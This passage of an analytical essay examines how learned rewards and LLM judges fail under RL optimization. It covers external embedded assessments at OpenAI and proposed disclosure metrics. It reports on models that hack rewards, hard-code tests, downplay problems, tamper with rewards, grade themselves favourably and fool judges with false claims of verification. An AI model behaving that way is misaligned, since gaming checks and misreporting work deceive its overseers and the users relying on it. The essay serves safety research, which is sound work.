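Two of the four projects look closely at training. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months investigating, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to undermine human control. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will see training checkpoints and records of OpenAI's interventions in training, and will publish a separate report on training incentives. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish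 what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

METR will use saved checkpoints and training outputs to study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date. This is probably the best opportunity so far for an outsider to observe how reward hacking develops during training at a closed lab.

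Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a narrower task. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking. Transluce takes no payment and will report which access requests OpenAI refused. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, along with the unredacted report. The fourth organization, Goodfire, will analyze what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

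Access during training matters because tests of a finished model can miss problems that arose earlier, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues. But the assessors are looking for dangerous behaviour, and a run that OpenAI ended early because its judge's scores had stopped tracking quality could produce a model that shows none. The published plans don't require anyone to report such a run.

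### Three numbers

A lab could fill much of this gap without revealing a recipe. It would take three saved versions of one flagship model, from the start of its RL training, nine-tenths of the way through and the end. On prompts where the reward was a learned one, it would score each version with the final training reward and with a gold measure that played no part in training, preferably careful human readers. It would then publish three numbers:

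- the share of the total rise in training reward that came in the last tenth of the run
- the share of the total rise in gold reward that came in the same period
- how many times the lab repaired a learned reward or went back to an earlier checkpoint because the policy was gaming one

Suppose training reward rose 8% and gold reward rose 7% in the last part of a run. Gold reward was still rising when the run stopped, so something other than overoptimization probably ended it. If gold reward had instead fallen 3%, the policy would have passed its peak. If both had risen but the lab had repaired the reward 15 times along the way, the reward would have lasted only because people kept fixing it.

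A lab could publish these numbers without disclosing a step count, a batch size, a prompt or a reward's weight. A rival would learn roughly how well the lab's rewards hold up under optimization. That has some commercial value, but arguably less than the years of pretraining data that OpenAI has already released. Labs would have to report on every new flagship model so that they could not pick their best run, and an embedded assessor could check the figures against the company's logs.

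## Whether learned rewards limit training on open-ended agentic tasks

People can supply a gold measure for chat answers because each one takes only a few minutes to read. But labs also want to train agents to do work that takes a person days, such as researching a question, designing a product, managing a project or writing a long report. No program can check whether such work is good, so labs can't train on it mainly with verifiers, which is how DeepSeek largely avoided the problem with R1. To train on these tasks directly, a lab needs a learned reward that holds up under harder conditions than those in the short-answer experiments.

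### What the grader has to do

Careful human review soon becomes impractical. If one RL step uses 64 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and an expert needs an hour to review an attempt, grading that step takes 1,024 hours, or about half a year of one person's working time. An LLM judge is much faster, but it still has to check each attempt in far less time than the attempt took to produce. When an agent reports that it compared 40 suppliers, the judge can either accept the claim or redo some of the comparisons.

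Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists things current models routinely do to score well, including hard-coding test cases, training on the test set and downplaying issues. A judge that can inspect and rerun the code has a reasonable chance of catching the first two. Downplaying is harder to catch in open-ended work, because the judge often learns about a problem only if the agent mentions it.

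The judge may also be less knowledgeable than the policy, particularly if a lab uses last year's model to grade this year's. METR tested models on a similar task, scoring philosophical arguments, and they fell short of human performance, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. An argument is much quicker to read than a week of an agent's work, so models can be worse graders than people even when length isn't the main difficulty.

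For some tasks, nobody can give a reliable grade before the training run ends. For example, it may take a year to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

### How hard tasks reward a judge's mistakes

Consider a judge that passes 95% of good work and 5% of bad work. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the share of rewarded attempts that are actually bad is

false share = 0.05(1 − p) / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

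The table applies this to 2,000 attempts.

| Success rate | Good attempts passed | Bad attempts passed | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,140 | 40 | 3% |
| 10% | 190 | 90 | 32% |
| 1% | 19 | 99 | 84% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. On the hardest tasks, most of its passes are wrong because bad attempts far outnumber good ones, just as most positive results from a decent medical test can be false when the disease is rare. To bring the share of wrong passes down to 10% at a 1% success rate, the judge could pass only about one bad attempt in 1,000. Passing all the good attempts instead of 95% of them would hardly lower that share.

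The damage from these false rewards depends on whether the policy can repeat them. If the judge errs at random, it might pass a bad report on one reading and fail it on the next. Every kind of bad work then earns a reward 5% of the time and good work earns one 95% of the time, so good work is still the best way to earn reward. The errors make learning slower and noisier, which can be a serious problem at a 1% success rate, but they don't push the policy toward bad work.

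Now suppose the judge's errors are consistent. Every bad attempt that passes contains a confident but false statement that the agent checked its work, and the judge passes every attempt with that statement. In the idealized version of RL that Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy, training only changes how often the policy produces each kind of attempt it could already make. After a very long run, the policy would make only attempts that pass, in the same relative proportions as at the start. With an initial success rate of 60%, about 97% of its final attempts would be good, but with an initial rate of 1%, only 16% would be good and the other 84% would rely on the false statement.

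Going from 1% to 16% is still a large improvement, but in this idealized case, training against the same judge could not improve the policy further. Real RL can also discover new kinds of attempt, both good ones and ones that fool the judge in new ways, so the actual result could be better or worse.

Success rates can be near zero on some open-ended work. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and had its own researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. If a lab had trained models on that task with a judge meant to reward useful evaluations, every reward for those designs would have been a mistake.

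### Evidence of a gap

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their CRUX project tests agents on long, messy tasks, including open-ended AI research. In the first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. This is good evidence that agents were still bad at that kind of research, but showing that the gap is growing would take repeated tests, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run with newer models.

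Data from inside the labs also suggest a gap. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, infers time horizons from models' benchmark scores and compares them with the labs' internal data. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October, but much more slowly than forecast.

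The internal figures describe real work, but the figures they are compared with are extrapolations, so extrapolation error may account for some of the 33-fold difference.

None of these results isolates the reward as the cause. Real work is messier than a benchmark and often depends on background the model lacks. Labs have also had commercial reasons to train on code first. A model may be bad at choosing research questions because it has had little training in choosing them, which could be due to an unreliable judge or a shortage of suitable tasks.

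A shortage of good environments is a serious rival explanation. Epoch AI's interviewees, some of them at companies that build environments for labs, said that preventing reward hacking takes a lot of iteration. This may be especially hard for outside companies that build open-ended tasks. If they can't train a frontier model on their own environment, hacks that only a strong model would find may first appear after a lab has bought the environment.

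*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* shows why such flaws matter. It describes language models trained with RL in four games, each with a deliberate loophole involving context-dependent compliance, proxy metrics, reward tampering, or self-evaluation. The models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to. The self-evaluation game is the most relevant here, because a lab without enough expert graders will be tempted to let the policy grade its own work, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2. But loopholes can also ruin environments with verifiers, so poor environments are only partial evidence that learned rewards are the bottleneck.

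### Why varied training may favor pleasing the grader

A lab that trains an agent for open-ended work needs many kinds of task, and probably many different rubrics. A trick that fools one judge may earn nothing from another, but this variety may not protect the lab. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL. The framework predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, and seeking reward is one such strategy.

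Training on more varied environments can make narrow tricks harder to learn relative to general ones. Suppose a lab has enough compute for 100,000 attempts, divided evenly among its environments. With ten environments, the policy gets 10,000 attempts to learn a trick that works in only one of them, such as adding a table because that environment's judge scores tables highly. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 100. In both cases, the policy can use all 100,000 attempts to practice working out what a grader rewards.

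*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay on the same question, uses a toy model of this competition. Each attempt either includes reasoning about the reward or doesn't. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win because it earns more from the start, or because the policy improves at it fast enough to overtake the alternative. The model then links environments, so that a habit or skill learned in one also becomes stronger in others, especially similar ones. As the number of environments grows, the effects of these links add up, and the habit that transfers best gains the most.

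In this model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more training environments it needs to take over, and the relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. As a made-up example, suppose 100 environments are enough when one attempt in 1,000 initially involves reward-seeking, and each tenfold drop in that rate triples the number needed. Then 900 environments would be enough at a starting rate of one in 100,000.

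The result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward helps on average and that it transfers at least as well as ordinary skill. The first seems more plausible for judged work than for maths. A policy that has learned that a verifier will check its answer against the correct one still has to solve the problem, whereas one that has learned which features a judge rewards in a report can often use that information immediately.

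Readers raised some good objections to the essay. One pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes well and isn't reward-seeking, so varied training should also favor honest general skills, which may prevail over reward-seeking. Another argued that reward-seeking might not be worth learning if it adds little to the ordinary skill a task already requires. The essay predicts that reward-seeking will generalize badly, but in a reply to another reader its author accepted that a reward-seeking model could also behave perfectly well in a new situation, for example by working out what a good reward model would score highly there.

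The measurements so far are mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 increasingly sided with its grader during RL. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this effect but didn't find it in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its RL with verifiers. Olmo 3 probably trained on a narrower range of tasks than o3, so the framework would predict less reward-seeking. But the two models differ in many other ways, including how much RL they had, so we can't tell from this comparison whether task variety was responsible.

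### The case that graders will keep up

The main evidence against a bottleneck is that models are getting better at work that is hard to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. On evaluation design, for example, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago the best were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than being useful, since none of the designs was useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of task to remain difficult to establish. The two ratings show progress, but we can't calculate a growth rate from them.

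METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a broader reason to doubt that learned rewards severely limit training. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, a severe limit from learned rewards might not show up in this evidence, because Anthropic's progress was measured partly with an index of benchmark scores, and most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check. The index could keep accelerating even if agents still wrote bad research papers.

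Better models should also make better judges. If the judge in the earlier example passed only 1% of bad work instead of 5%, the false share at a 10% success rate would fall from 32% to about 9%. But labs also move on to harder tasks. If the lab used its better judge on tasks with a 1% success rate, the false share would be 51%, higher than the original 32%. Judges therefore have to improve fast enough to keep up with the difficulty of the tasks that labs want to train on.

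A second judge could help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first one's. If each judge passes 5% of bad attempts, requiring both to pass an attempt would let through only 0.25% of the bad ones. When 1% of attempts succeed, this would cut the share of passed attempts that are bad from 84% to about 22%. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models often share errors, and a second judge doesn't help when both wrongly accept the same confident statement.

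Dividing the work into parts and grading each one is probably more promising. If a project has ten parts and the policy gets each one right 63% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole project right only about 1% of the time. When a judge grades the finished project, 84% of the rewards it gives go to incorrect work, compared with only 3% when the same judge grades one part at a time. Some parts may also have verifiers, since a program can check whether a data analysis runs and whether a quotation appears in its source.

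This approach may be vulnerable to the kind of failure Karpathy saw, since the judge that his policy exploited with "dhdhdhdh" was one that labs had hoped to use for grading partial solutions. Grading the parts can also miss flaws in the whole, because a paper can have a sound analysis, accurate citations and clear prose and still address a question that nobody needs answered. The choice of question is the hardest part to check and perhaps the most valuable.

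Moonshot's recipe for Kimi K2.5 already divides the reward similarly, with LLM judges supplementing the verifiers for coding and search agents. A leading developer evidently finds learned rewards useful for agentic work, but this is far from showing that they would hold up through a long training run on research or management, where a judge would have to decide whether the task had been done well at all.

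Labs may also need less RL on open-ended tasks than assumed so far. If planning and checking skills learned from code and maths transfer, an agent could become a better researcher without being rewarded for research. R1 improved on factual questions after RL on reasoning alone, though its writing hardly benefited. The progress that METR measured could come from this kind of transfer, from better judges, or from better pretraining. If most of it comes from transfer, overoptimization doesn't limit training on these tasks today, because labs aren't optimizing heavily against learned rewards there, and it would become a limit only once transfer stopped producing gains.

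### Results that would move each side

The best test would train copies of one agent on the same long tasks with the same compute, using an LLM judge for some copies and a more trusted grader for the others. Experts would then compare the agents' work without knowing which grader had been used. If they saw little difference, that would suggest any bottleneck lies elsewhere. If they strongly preferred the work of the agents trained with the trusted grader, researchers would still need to check whether the other agents' work had improved and then declined during training before blaming overoptimization.

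Expert grading throughout training would be far too expensive, but researchers could instead use tasks with hidden results that can be checked automatically. For example, an agent might spend hours building a model to forecast hospital admissions and then write a report on it. An LLM judge would read the report and assign the reward, while the forecasts' accuracy on later data that neither the agent nor the judge had seen would serve as the gold reward. Researchers could then track the gold reward for thousands of steps at little cost. A bad result would be more informative than a good one, because a judge that passed this test might still fail on work with no hidden answer.

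Repeating the CRUX tests in a year would help assess the forecasts. By then, at METR's current rate, time horizons on software tasks would have grown about tenfold. If expert reviewers still rejected agents' papers as firmly, the view of Kapoor and colleagues would look much stronger, and transfer from checkable tasks would look weak. If reviewers began to accept the papers, the gap would matter less, even if the judges still had flaws.

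To test whether reward-seeking grows with the number of training environments, researchers could train the same model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments with equal compute and measure the grader gap each time, the way Højmark and colleagues measured it for o3. A gap that widened with more environments would support Apollo Research's prediction. If the gap stayed the same, labs could add more kinds of judged tasks with less worry that they were also training the model to predict what its graders reward.
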